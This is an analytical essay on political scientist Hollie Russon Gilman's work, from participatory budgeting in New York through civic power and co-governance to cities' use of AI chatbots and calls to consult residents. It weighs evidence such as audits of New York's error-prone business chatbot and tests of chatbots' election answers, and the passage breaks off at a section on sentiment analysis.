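# Hollie Russon Gilman on generative AI, public participation and civic governance

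## From participatory budgeting to civic technology, up to 2017

Hollie Russon Gilman is a political scientist at New America, a think tank in Washington, who studies how residents can share in government decisions. Her early work dealt with participatory budgeting, a process in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. More recently she has written essays on cities and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Both subjects concern the part residents play in public decisions. A city that uses AI to answer questions or sort public comments has to decide how much say its residents get, and Gilman had already watched politicians and volunteers work that out in decisions about park repairs and school laptops.

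She earned her doctorate in Harvard's Department of Government. Georgetown University's Beeck Center, where she was later a fellow, calls her dissertation the first academic study of participatory budgeting in the United States. She then served in the Obama White House as Open Government and Innovation Advisor, working on a second-term agenda that included support for participatory budgeting. She has therefore promoted the process as well as studied it, which is relevant when reading her judgments of it. New America's biography lists her as a senior fellow in its Political Reform program and an affiliate fellow at Harvard's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. The dates of the Harvard fellowship are unclear. Harvard Kennedy School, which houses the center, gives 2016–2023, while undated biographies at New America and Sunnylands list the fellowship as current.

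### How participatory budgeting works

Participatory budgeting began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the leftist Workers' Party introduced it after two decades of military rule. It reached the United States in 2009, when a Chicago alderman, Joe Moore, used it to allocate his ward's discretionary money. In *Engaging Citizens* (2016), a paper for the Ash Center, Gilman breaks the process into four steps, and New York City's 2011–12 pilot went through all four.

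Information sessions come first, so that residents learn what public projects cost and what they do, and neighborhood assemblies follow. At the New York assemblies, which began in October 2011, the council member spoke, then people broke into small groups and named things they wanted built or repaired. Volunteers signed up as budget delegates and met roughly every other week from November to February in committees on subjects such as parks, transportation and education. They sifted the assembly ideas, visited sites and took their drafts to city agencies, whose staff told them what a project would cost and whether the rules allowed it. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, residents commented on the drafts at a second round of assemblies in February, and the vote took place in March 2012.

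Council members had provided capital funds, which pay for physical things such as a playground but not for staff or running costs. Celina Su, a political scientist who sat on the pilot's steering and research committees, reports in *Whose Budget?* (2012) that 12% of ideas failed for that reason alone. The rules on who could take part were looser. Someone who worked in a district or had a child at school there could serve as a delegate, and any resident aged 18 or over could vote, citizen or not. Council members legally kept control of the money, so the vote was binding only because they had promised to honor it.

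An opinion poll on spending could also produce a list of favorite projects, but without public deliberation, in which people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they reach a judgment. Gilman draws on the theory of Joshua Cohen, Amy Gutmann, Dennis Thompson and others that exchanging reasons brings more considerations to light and helps people settle on the better argument. She also cites critics, some of whom fear that discussion gives the most practiced speakers more influence, and others that it leaves people more entrenched. In *Transformative Deliberations* (2012), her article on the New York pilot, Gilman argues that deliberation is necessary but not sufficient. She says participation must also bind the government and be capable of becoming routine, and that citizens should help design it.

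### The New York pilot and "Democracy Reinvented"

Four of New York's 51 council members ran the pilot, and together they put about $5 million to a vote. The Urban Justice Center's *Participatory Budgeting in NYC* (2012), which summarizes the official evaluation, reports that the pilot engaged 8,850 people, including 2,138 at the assemblies, 251 budget delegates and almost 6,000 voters. A council district has some 160,000 residents, so about one in a hundred residents of the four districts voted.

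The budget voters were a more mixed group than the usual electorate. In District 8, which takes in East Harlem and part of the Bronx, Latinos made up 39% of voters in the 2009 council election and 48% in the budget vote. People from households with incomes below $10,000 a year made up 4% and 22%. Poorer households were still underrepresented compared with the whole population. Across the four districts, the median household income was about $54,000, but only 37% of budget voters had household incomes below $50,000. Su adds that Spanish speakers served as delegates at rates close to those of English speakers, while speakers of Haitian Creole, Cantonese and Mandarin did not. Organizers had too little money for outreach to these groups and relied on volunteers for translation.

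Gilman followed budget committees in all four districts through that winter and also drew on interviews and survey data. The fieldwork became her dissertation and then *Democracy Reinvented* (2016), for which she also did research in Boston in 2014. Her main finding was a conflict built into the process. Organizers wanted both projects that agencies could deliver soon and a full, open discussion among residents, and the same committee meeting had to serve both goals.

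Gilman's 2012 article describes how this worked in two districts. In one, which she calls District A to protect the participants, a well-organized facilitator had delegates circulate their proposals by email before the last meeting at which the ballot was settled, arrived with notes on each, and allowed no discussion. Most delegates were pleased to get home early. One woman was absent. Her project, which combined art and culture, had needed approval from several agencies and failed to get it. She complained that "no one gave my project a chance" because it was not "cookie-cutter." In District C, the facilitator had no training and missed about half the meetings. One session started 45 minutes late, and everybody spoke, but nobody left with a next step. The committee kept a project much like one that a facilitator elsewhere had removed, even after council members and organizers told the delegates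 it was unlikely to work. The project drew few votes, but the delegates said they would put it on the ballot again.

Gilman sees merit in both discussion and firm facilitation. In District B, where one delegate had left a meeting in tears, firm facilitation kept a divided group on task and helped its members get to know each other. She concludes that meetings should be structured to produce results, with room for less realistic ideas. She also finds that the outcome depended heavily on the facilitator's skill, the agencies' constraints and the makeup of the district. If the choice of facilitator decides whether a project survives, that conflicts with the theory she started from, in which the better argument should decide.

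Gilman classed 62% of the funded projects as conventional and 38% as innovative, compared with 15% innovative in matched districts without participatory budgeting. The gap is large, but it rests on few projects. Participedia's lists include 26 winning projects, and 38% of those would be ten. Gilman also sorted the projects herself, and in *Re-Engaging the Disenfranchised* (2016), a review of her book, Su wished for a fuller account of how she did it.

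Gilman puts less weight on the projects than on what she calls civic rewards: knowledge of how government works, direct contact with officials, and a sense of belonging. In her dissertation, *The Participatory Turn*, she describes the material results as "relatively modest" and the civic rewards as more substantial, but warns that the process takes a great deal of participants' time and wears them out. Two reviewers close to the movement accepted much of this but objected to the emphasis. The reviewer for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, from the nonprofit Participatory Budgeting Project, which advised the pilot, argued that the promise of real power brings people in, though civic rewards may keep them coming. Su focused on equity, which the New York rulebook listed as a main goal but the book treats briefly. She pointed out that agency staff decided what counted as feasible, and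 that one participant said he had learned to "think small," dropping affordable housing for projects he knew would pass. Su's objection seems to me the more damaging, because participants can enjoy all of Gilman's civic rewards while agencies still make the important choices.

Close observation is a good way to learn how a committee comes to drop a project, and a study of a pilot year can show that such a process is workable, but it cannot show much about lasting effects. The four council members and the participants had all volunteered, and Gilman expected the novelty of the first year to fade. None of the winning projects had been built when the fieldwork ended.

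Carlson, Reynolds and Johnson (2021) later tested one of the larger hopes for participatory budgeting, that taking part makes people more active citizens. In *Testing the Participation Hypothesis*, they linked New York's participatory budgeting voters to the state's voter file and matched them with similar people in districts that had not adopted the process. Participants became 8.4 percentage points more likely to vote in regular elections, and the effect was larger among groups that often vote less, including young, Black and lower-income people. Matching can only account for recorded traits, and participants may already have been growing more interested in politics, in which case the true effect is smaller. Even so, the study is stronger evidence for Gilman's civic rewards than a pilot could be.

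Participatory budgeting has lasted in New York City but has not become routine citywide. According to the New York City Council (2026), 22 districts in April 2026 put $22 million to a vote open to anyone aged 11 or over, online or in person. In 2016–17, 31 districts had put over $40 million to a vote. Su (2026), in *Towards a "PB+"*, says the process has a "mixed reputation at best" and finds that it still lacks adequate evaluation.

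### Civic technology

Civic technology means digital tools meant to help residents deal with government or take part in its decisions. The New York pilot used little of it. Residents submitted 180 ideas online in District 39 in Brooklyn but only eight in District 32 in Queens, and everyone voted on paper. Su sat in the working group that wrote the rules for online participation. Some members doubted that people at home would weigh the proposals as carefully as people at an assembly.

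Gilman partly shared the doubt. In the book she describes a rapid exchange of fourteen emails among delegates about how to choose projects. It spared them the tension of arguing face to face, but it risked silencing anyone who could not write quick, confident English. "Digital tools alone simply cannot replace face-to-face interactions," she writes. Yet she also praised New York's digital ballots as an example for other cities and looked to technology to help the process grow. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s reviewer saw a paradox in this, because moving participation online removes the company of other people, which is much of what keeps participants involved.

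Early evidence from New York supports both her hope and her worry. The German Marshall Fund's *Update the Vote* reports that the number of voters rose 45% in the 2016–17 cycle, partly because of online voting and partly because of more outreach, but that turnout did not rise equally across groups. Su's review cites earlier research in the city that found a similar pattern: people who heard of the process by word of mouth were more likely to have low incomes, and those who found it online were more likely to be white and better off. Online voting makes the last step easier, but not the months of committee work before it, where the deliberation happens.

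Gilman published two pieces on the subject in 2017. "Civic Tech for Urban Collaborative Governance," in the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*, treats digital tools as part of collaborative governance (co-governance), in which officials and residents share decision-making power. This is a demanding standard, because a tool can make a city easier to deal with without giving residents any more power over its decisions.

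The other piece, *A 21st-Century Town Hall?* (Tannenwald and Russon-Gilman, 2017), is a teaching case written for New America's Open Technology Institute. It covers three ventures. In Chicago, Brett Goldstein, the city's first chief data officer, built WindyGrid, which gave city staff a live picture of events during the 2012 NATO summit, and his successors later opened a version to residents. Neighborly, a California company, raised about $3 million online for some 60 community projects and then moved into municipal bonds, hoping to let ordinary people invest in their own towns. In Boston, the Mayor's Office of New Urban Mechanics worked with Emerson College on Community PlanIt, an online game in which residents complete challenges, discuss local plans and win money for local causes.

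These are very different kinds of participation. Chicago's system informed people, and Neighborly offered a stake to those with savings to invest. Only the Boston game was built around discussion. Residents took to it when the topic was the city's plans for climate change, but were much less enthusiastic when the topic was whether transit passes should replace school buses for middle school students, a question on which families stood to lose something. Tannenwald and Gilman call the game "exceptionally successful," citing its 17 uses and an academic evaluation, though one of the evaluation's two authors directed the lab that developed the game.

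They are more careful about civic technology as a whole. They do not try to measure its impact, and they conclude that whether it can reinvigorate citizen engagement "remains to be seen." They give much of the credit in their three stories to what people did: Goldstein recruited successors, Neighborly's founder persisted, and the Boston staff asked what sort of conversation they wanted before they chose a tool.

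## Civic power and a public say over algorithms, 2018–2022

Residents' say in New York's participatory budgeting depended on a promise from a few council members. Gilman wrote her next book with K. Sabeel Rahman, a law professor who was then president of the think tank Demos. It is about how communities can gain influence over government decisions that lasts after a sympathetic official leaves, which Gilman and Rahman call civic power.

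### The argument of "Civic Power"

*Civic Power* (Rahman and Gilman, 2019) grew out of the Gettysburg Project, a group of organizers, reformers, funders and academics that began meeting at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2013. Rahman and Gilman treat Donald Trump's election as a symptom of an older problem, the unequal distribution of political power. In their account, organized interests shape policy more than the general public does, and some interests organize far better than others. Business groups built up their lobbying from the 1970s onward, while unions and other mass-membership bodies declined and advocacy groups run by professional staff took over much of their work. These advocacy groups can lobby skillfully, but they have fewer ordinary members. Rahman and Gilman add that racial and gender exclusion keeps many people from having any political influence.

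Gilman and Rahman criticize much democratic reform for what they call the "good governance ethos," the belief that government will serve people better if it becomes more civil, open and informed, and if reformers can keep politics out of it. They accept that such reforms have value, but information does not give people the means to act on it. If a housing agency publishes its data, a landlords' association with a full-time lobbyist can use the figures the same week, while tenants without an organization can only read them. The criticism also covers civic technology and open government, which was part of Gilman's own earlier field. She and Rahman warn that new tools in government risk "making policy invisible, without feedback loops to engage citizens."

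They want changes in both communities and government. Communities need organizations that have real members and home-grown leaders and that keep going between campaigns. In *Rebuilding Democratic Infrastructure*, a paper that draws on the book, Gilman and Rahman (2019) use the term "civic capacity" for the ability of people and groups to mobilize, organize and make political claims. Government agencies need enough authority and staff to act on what communities ask for, as well as "hooks and levers." Gilman explained in a 2021 interview with the Center on National Security that hooks bring people into the governing process and levers let them exercise power there. For example, a public hearing is a hook, and a binding vote on a budget is a lever.

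Each change depends on the other. A strong tenants' union gains little from an agency that has no power over rents, and an agency that merely opens its meetings will hear mostly from groups that are already organized. The 2019 paper uses the sociologist Charles Tilly's definition of democracy, which requires consultation between state and public to be "mutually binding." Ordinary consultation does not bind officials, who can listen and then do as they had planned.

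Gilman and Rahman had made a shorter version of the case a year earlier in *Building Democratic Infrastructure*, an essay for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* written with Elena Souris, then a researcher at New America (Gilman, Rahman and Souris, 2018). They point out that canvassing, petitions and voter registration leave people with little to do once the election is over. Their example of organizing is Faith in Texas, a Dallas group that brought Baptist, Muslim and Pentecostal leaders together against predatory payday lending, partly by appealing to religious teaching on usury. Their example of government reform is New York City's Public Engagement Unit, which began work in 2015. It sent staff door to door to find people at risk of eviction and connect them with free lawyers, and it signed people up for rental subsidies and health coverage.

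The New York example does not fit the argument well. Gilman and her co-authors write that relationships between residents and government become more meaningful only when "engagement is tied to power," and the essay's standard is a share in decisions. Yet they praise the unit because taking part brings residents tangible benefits. A tenant who gets a lawyer has gained something important, but she has no more say over the city's housing policy than before.

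### Putting algorithms to residents

Gilman applied these ideas to AI in an interview with Katherine Hillenbrand, *The Future of Civic Engagement*, for Data-Smart City Solutions, a project at Harvard's Ash Center. The interview took place around the time of the book's publication, years before ChatGPT. Hillenbrand asked whether cities should consult people differently about high-tech matters such as self-driving cars than about potholes. Gilman thought the method mattered less than who was involved. She said poorer communities and communities of color might suffer most from new technologies, so they needed to be "front and center" in discussions, whether the subject was algorithmic decision-making or the use of public space.

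She also rejected the assumption that such subjects are too complex for the public. A city can narrow a large issue to questions that people can discuss, then build a structured process around them. For this to work, officials have to "give up a little bit of their power" and treat residents as people who help make policy rather than as customers. City staff also need time and rewards for the work. Otherwise, she said, it falls to a few enthusiasts who already have demanding jobs.

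Gilman and Souris took up the same problem in *New Technology Reveals the Persistent Flaws in U.S. Democracy*, an essay that New America published in June 2019 and then included in the collection *A New Politics Beyond 2020*. They write that governments usually ask for the public's views on tangible things such as public housing, and that a biased algorithm is harder to discuss because its workings are invisible. As a hopeful example, they cite San Francisco, where the Board of Supervisors had just banned city agencies from using facial-recognition software, with some exemptions for prosecutors. Groups concerned with racial justice, LGBTQ rights, immigrants and homeless people had mobilized around the issue.

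The San Francisco case supports part of Gilman's argument by showing that organized groups can win a decision about AI, as "Civic Power" gives reason to hope. It does not test her proposal to narrow a technical question and put it to residents, because the coalition won by getting elected politicians to pass a law.

Gilman gave Hillenbrand three signs that a city's engagement is real: the participants include people "beyond the usual suspects," there are real decisions to make with some power attached, and officials have to explain why if they cannot do what the community wants.

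In an invented case that illustrates how the signs would apply, a city plans to buy software that ranks applicants for subsidized apartments. "Should we use AI?" is too broad to settle in an evening, so staff divide it into narrower questions. Should an eviction six years ago lower a family's rank? Should a family in a shelter move ahead of one that has waited longer? Can a caseworker overrule the software, and how does an applicant appeal?

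If the city only announces a hearing, it will probably get housing nonprofits and a few regulars. Gilman's first sign requires it to find people on the waiting list, including some it has turned down before. She suggests going to community centers and grocery stores, holding meetings at different times, and providing childcare, food and money for transportation. The second sign requires the city to hold the discussions before it signs the contract, and to be ready to write the answers into it. The third requires the city to tell participants why if it keeps old evictions in the ranking against their advice.

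Gilman argues that "residents are the experts in their neighborhoods," which is her general answer to officials who might doubt that more than a few of these residents could judge the software. Her essay with Souris gives an example from Philadelphia, where a design lab in the mayor's office worked with the city's homeless services office to improve its intake process. People entering the system had been required to give up their food, which they found demoralizing, and the office decided to change the rule. Seeing the problem took no technical training, though having gone through intake helped.

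This kind of knowledge would be useful in the housing case, where applicants could tell the city that a hospital stay had led to an eviction, or that a shelter's address had made them miss a letter. They could not tell from their own experience that the software ranked disabled applicants lower than similar applicants without disabilities, because someone would have to compare results across thousands of applications to see that. Gilman's answer therefore works well for the rules a system should follow and for its effects on people's lives, but it works for hidden errors only if the city also pays for independent testing and shows residents the results.

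Narrowing the question also gives a good deal of power to whoever does it. If staff offer choices only about evictions and appeals, residents cannot say that the city should not buy the software. Celina Su had made a similar complaint about the power of agency staff in participatory budgeting. A city could show all three of Gilman's signs and still leave out the question its residents cared about most. To avoid this, residents would need to help choose the questions as well as answer them.

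### Co-governance in practice

By 2022 Gilman was collecting cases of co-governance. She and Mark Schmitt, the director of New America's Political Reform program, set out the idea in *Building Public Trust Through Collaborative Governance*. In their view, co-governance gives residents decision-making power, backs that power with resources, and builds relationships that last beyond a single campaign. They see little value in "listening sessions" where officials don't commit to acting. They want to move participation up Sherry Arnstein's "ladder," a 1969 scale that runs from token involvement to real control.

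The cases appear in *Revitalizing Civic Engagement through Collaborative Governance*, a December 2022 New America report by Braxton, Ahmad and colleagues. Its subtitle includes the phrase "Stories of Success." Most of its listed authors are the people Gilman and her colleagues interviewed, so the facts come mainly from those who ran the projects.

Seattle's Equitable Development Initiative is the clearest example of shared power. The community group Puget Sound Sage and 20 other organizations led by people of color won the program from the city in 2016, when rising land prices were driving out poorer residents. It helps community organizations buy and control property for uses such as affordable housing, clinics and childcare. Abdirahman Yussuf, an organizer at Sage, told Gilman and Lizbeth Lucero that the program had granted over $75 million to 25 organizations in five years and had a budget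 of $25 million a year. A community advisory committee, made up mostly of community leaders of color, decides who gets the grants.

The committee is a lever in the book's terms. It decides on substantial sums every year, and the money has gone to organizations that might otherwise have struggled to buy land. Yussuf's figures do not show whether fewer people had to leave their neighborhoods, which was the program's goal.

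Residents of Lexington, Kentucky, had much less power. Richard Young, who directs the local organization CivicLex, complained that the public spoke at the final council meeting, when members were simply approving what they had already settled. His group interviewed a thousand people about how they dealt with city government, then worked with residents and officials on recommendations for letting the public in earlier. At the time of the interview, the council was still considering them. In New York, residents provided useful information but did not decide anything. Adrienne Lever, who directs the city's Public Engagement Unit, said in the same report that the unit had passed on what it learned from tenants, and that the city's chief housing officer had used much of it in a housing plan. The tenant helpline had taken more than 100,000 calls.

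Gilman, Schmitt and colleagues also count as co-governance a campaign for paid family leave in Delaware, where a coalition of about fifty groups pressed legislators until they passed a law. This is successful lobbying, and "Civic Power" explains well why it matters, but calling it co-governance makes the term too broad. In *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance* (2026), Amy Lerman, a political scientist at Berkeley, uses a stricter definition, under which a public agency and outsiders make decisions together through a formal process. She finds little rigorous evidence that co-governance consistently raises trust, reduces polarization or leads to better policy, and adds that its advocates, facilitators and funders all have an interest in calling each experiment a success. The New America cases show that a city can share power with residents, but not how often the results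 are good.

Seattle also raises the question of whom organized groups speak for. Yussuf works for one of the groups that campaigned for the program, and he sits on the committee that awards its money. An organization outside that network might reasonably ask how the committee chooses among people its members know.

Gilman has two answers to this kind of worry. In the 2021 interview she distinguishes grassroots groups from "grass-tops" ones, which have their headquarters in Washington and only look as if they belong to a community. Her book with Rahman argues that the alternative to organizing poorer people is seldom a neutral process. Lerman's evidence supports this. People who attend public hearings on zoning, for example, tend to be older, whiter and wealthier than their neighbors, so an open invitation favors those who already have influence.

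These are good reasons to help more people organize, but they do not show that a group speaks for people outside it. A tenants' union can have thousands of active members and still care more about current tenants than about families on the waiting list. In a toolkit that followed the report, Gilman, Levin and Tang treat civic education, relationship building and leadership development as essential first steps. Puget Sound Sage already runs a six-month course for new leaders of color, which Yussuf took himself. It includes workshops on city budgets, and Sage places graduates on public boards. Such training is a practical answer to the objection about expertise, but it can also widen the gap between a group and the people outside it, because someone who has spent six months learning how a city works is no longer a typical resident.

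Choosing people at random, as citizens' assemblies do, avoids some of this. But Lerman points out that a small random group may include only one or two members of a minority, or none, and that some of those invited will not come. For the housing software, a city might do best to seat both tenants' groups and applicants drawn at random from the waiting list. The applicants would know what it is like to wait, and the groups would still be there to complain if the software failed a year later.

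## AI in city services and the call to consult residents first, 2023–2024

In March 2023, little more than three months after ChatGPT's public release, Gilman and Grace Levin published an essay on AI and cities, *The Digital Tools Unlocking Democracy In Our Cities* (Gilman and Levin, 2023), in Next City, an online magazine about urban policy. They begin by saying that social media and other digital tools have spread misinformation and weakened trust in civic and political institutions, while AI and virtual reality raise new concerns about surveillance, bias, automation and exploitation. They add that the nature of these technologies "seems antithetical" to collective decision-making.

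Even so, they recommend several digital tools. Helsinki's youth service runs participatory budgeting for 12- to 17-year-olds in schools, in youth centers and online, and has tried using AI to find common themes in surveys and online votes. The city has also tested Green Kalasatama, a phone app that lets residents place virtual trees in their surroundings to help plan green space. Taiwan has used Pol.is, an online platform that applies machine learning to people's opinions, in disputes such as how to regulate Uber. Louisville has used it for discussions of public safety and the environment.

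None of these was a generative chatbot. In the Helsinki budget, young people's influence comes from the vote, and they would keep all of it if the city stopped using the AI. This makes the hopes in the essay easier to reconcile with the fears. Most of the harm described in its opening comes from products that companies run for their own purposes, while the Helsinki software serves a process with its own rules.

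### The examples of 2024

In *Cities Are at the Forefront of AI and Civic Engagement*, also for Next City, Gilman and Sarah Jacob (2024) discuss how cities use AI in their daily work. Boston was using it to analyze calls to 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems such as potholes. Gilman and Jacob say the analysis can quickly show which neighborhoods get better service, leaving officials more time to fix the disparities. This way of improving services does not need generative AI. Boston's technology teams found their first use for generative AI in May 2024, a month after the essay, when they had Google's Gemini write titles for more than 1,100 City Council votes. Williams, Beery and colleagues report this in *People Powered Gen AI* (2024), a paper by researchers at MIT and Boston University, City of Boston officials and others.

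Records of 311 calls also depend on who calls. If people on one street have given up reporting broken lights, the data will show few problems there, and the analysis may miss a neighborhood it was supposed to help.

Boti, the Buenos Aires chatbot, works through WhatsApp. It answers questions about services such as bike sharing and social programs, and it can pass sensitive matters, such as domestic abuse, to a human operator. Gilman and Jacob say it has over 5 million users a month, and more than 11 million in some months, in a city of about three million people. *Boti, the City's WhatsApp!*, a case study from the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory, gives the same figures for conversations rather than users, with 5 million in an average month and a record 11 million in January 2022.

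Boti also made little use of generative AI when the essay appeared. It had been on WhatsApp since February 2019, but in July 2024 a city official was still describing tests of generative AI in "very small and very limited flows," according to BNamericas' *GenAI from the block*. *Meet Boti*, a 2025 paper by Rappan, Blasi and colleagues, describes a generative assistant that the city built with Amazon's cloud business to answer questions about government procedures. ZenML's summary of the project, *AI-Powered Government Service Assistant with Advanced RAG and Multi-Agent Architecture* (2025), reports that the system's first choice among more than 1,300 procedures was correct 98.9% of the time. This is a good result for finding the right procedure, but it does not measure whether the assistant's answers are correct. An assistant can find the right page on renewing a license and still get the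 fee wrong.

In July 2026 Buenos Aires launched BAX, a generative AI app that residents use by chat or voice to make appointments, file complaints and retrieve documents. City officials report more than 110,000 downloads in three weeks and more than 125,000 conversations (City of Buenos Aires, *BAX, la aplicación de inteligencia artificial de la Ciudad*, 2026). Jorge Macri, the head of the city government, says tasks that used to take 15 or 20 minutes can now take one minute. It is unclear whether BAX will replace Boti.

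The city's figures show demand and convenience but provide little information about accuracy or privacy. BAX users must log in with a verified digital identity, which makes Gilman's 2023 concern about surveillance more pressing. The digital-rights organization Derechos Digitales (2025) warned in a study of Boti that large-scale data collection can produce detailed profiles of people without their knowledge and expose them to discrimination or manipulation.

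The Uruguayan example, SomosUna, is a partnership between the Inter-American Development Bank and Next2MyLife to prevent gender-based violence. It combines training, technology and a community of volunteer helpers. In April 2024 it did not yet use AI, generative or otherwise. Gilman and Jacob write that the project "will leverage" the technology to strengthen the network and provide immediate assistance. If it works, women at risk will get help sooner, but the project gives them no new part in public decisions.

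San José started the GovAI Coalition in November 2023. Gilman and Jacob put its membership at more than 400 public servants from 150 local governments, who help each other set up their own rules for AI. The coalition can influence how cities adopt AI, but its members are officials, so residents gain a say only if a member city gives them one.

The European Union's ITHACA project matches the essay's title most closely, because it explores how AI might be used in civic participation and local government. But it was only exploring these uses, and none of the five examples gave residents a share in a decision.

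### Consulting residents before adoption

Gilman and Jacob's main argument is that before settling on any of these uses, local governments "must pre-engage the public to determine the role that AI should play." This engagement, together with public education, would then inform the ethical standards cities use to assess AI.

If a city asked shop owners about a chatbot that explains city rules to businesses, they might say that they would accept a slow answer but not a wrong one about wages, and that they want someone they can call when the answer is unclear. Their employees might ask for more, since they lose money if the boss gets bad advice. A city that consulted only the chatbot's expected users would not hear from these employees.

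According to Gilman and Jacob, local officials already recognize the need for a public discussion to inform their standards. Their examples show little sign of this, and Boti had been answering residents for five years. "Inform" is also a weak verb given Gilman's earlier argument that engagement needs real power behind it, since officials can let a discussion inform their standards and still write whatever they like.

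In October 2023 New York City announced both a plan for responsible AI and a chatbot for business owners in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). In early 2024 two news organizations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested the chatbot and found that some of its advice would break the law if followed. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that its answers indicated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers (a federal rent subsidy), and shops could refuse cash. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

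Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had warned that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time," referring to a wrong answer from an Air Canada chatbot that led to a lawsuit, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Yet the city kept its own chatbot online. Staff improved some answers and apparently limited the questions it would take. They also told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, so business owners who used it to learn the rules had to check the answers themselves.

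The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes continuing problems with the chatbot. When auditors asked the same question about business trash twice, it had no information the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. It also failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but succeeded once the auditors used a more usual word order. They warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

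The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had left out some questions. Counting every question, they put accuracy in August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%, which means that as many as one question in seven did not get an accurate answer. Of the 70 people who rated an answer that July and August, 50 were unhappy. The office instead divided complaints by all responses, for a rate of about 2%. Neither figure measures error well, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating, and a shopkeeper who gets a confident wrong answer may have no reason to complain.

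By February 4, 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down, almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice. Press coverage and a budget gap led to the removal. Consultation had little to do with it, and the city's plan for responsible AI had not brought it about. A member of the new mayor's transition team saw the coverage and proposed cutting the chatbot to save money. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars.

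A binding consultation would have needed a way to stop the launch. Before the city hired a supplier, a panel of shop owners, workers and tenants could have decided which mistakes were unacceptable. An independent tester could then have turned their list into a test of a few hundred questions about wages, rents and licenses, with a pass mark. The city would have had to publish the results and keep the chatbot offline if it failed. That duty would have to be in a law to survive a change of mayor, and the supplier's contract would need the same terms.

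The duty would also have to apply again whenever the tool changed. In March 2025, a year after the errors became public, New York extended the chatbot from business questions to 311 services generally. A binding rule would have required the city to return to the panel first, with new test results and probably new members, since people asking about childcare or cash assistance could be harmed in different ways. "Pre-engage" most naturally means one round of talks before adoption, which would not have covered this expansion.

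### Human checking

Williams and colleagues put more weight on having people check what the AI produces. At one of their workshops in Boston, participants used generative AI to map 311 complaints about potholes. The map appeared at once and impressed them, until 311 experts noticed that it covered only the previous month. A search for complaints about rats found nothing because the city's data used the word "rodent." Fixing both problems required knowing how the city keeps its records. Someone who knows the data therefore still has to spend time on the results, which qualifies Gilman and Jacob's hope that AI will relieve officials of data analysis.

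This kind of checking works when an employee sees the output before the public does. Nobody can read every reply from a chatbot that holds millions of conversations a month. One Boston official wondered whether the AI could check its own answers and send the doubtful ones to 311 staff. That would catch answers that vary, like New York's on trash, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Checking from outside is even harder. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the New York chatbot's mistakes "have been addressed," but the city's auditors were still finding unreliable answers the following year. Williams and colleagues also wrote that the failure added to a general mistrust of chatbots for essential public information. That is plausible, and Gilman feared the same for public institutions, but their paper is based on a literature review and workshops in Boston, not a survey of New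 Yorkers. The evidence that the chatbot gave bad advice is much stronger than the evidence of its effect on trust.

Like Gilman and Jacob, Williams and colleagues want communities to help decide how AI tools shape their dealings with the city, and to help design guidelines for generative AI. The two groups differ mainly in where they start. As with the housing software, residents can best decide whether people facing eviction should have to deal with a chatbot at all, but experts are needed to find out whether the chatbot works.

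### Chatbots that no city runs

Residents also ask commercial chatbots about public matters. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) published results from a test of seven AI services before the November midterms. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to the services for 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

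In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's report on the test. In that report, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it found comparable results on the web version.

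A separate test by *The Washington Post* also found frequent errors. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analyzed more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT's guide for one Missouri address included a Senate race that was not on the ballot. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicized partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information, so good sources alone did not prevent errors.

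These tests support Gilman and Levin's concern about misinformation, though they do not show how many people acted on a wrong answer. Gilman and Jacob's remedy does not address this problem, because even if a city held excellent discussions about AI, its residents would still ask ChatGPT when the polls close, and OpenAI would set the standards for the answers.

Local governments have some influence over what a chatbot can find. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish. Election offices could start by publishing more pages in Spanish, which would also help voters who never use a chatbot.

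## Online public input and citizens' assemblies, 2025–2026

In April 2025, Gilman and Sarah Jacob wrote again about digital participation for Next City. *Tech Can Help Cities Rebuild Civic Life, If We Let People In* (Russon Gilman and Jacob, 2025) argues that the tools cities are trying out make participation easier, "amplify collective intelligence, not just individual opinions," and restore trust by showing residents that their ideas count. The claim about trust depends on officials, because no tool can show residents that their ideas count if the city ignores them.

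Russon Gilman and Jacob seem aware of this. They ask who controls the platforms and the data, how input becomes policy, whether anyone tells participants what happened to it, and what separates "sentiment mining, analysis, and genuine deliberation." The question about control applies to one of their own suggestions in New America's *Political Reform Year in Review 2025* (2025), that organizers hold moderated discussions of subjects such as housing policy on Discord, a commercial chat service. These discussions would reach people who would never come to a hearing, but the company would keep the records and set the terms.

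### From opinion mapping to deliberation

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts comments by the opinion or feeling they express. A city that runs it on a hundred comments about buses can estimate how many of the writers are unhappy, but the writers don't learn anything about each other.

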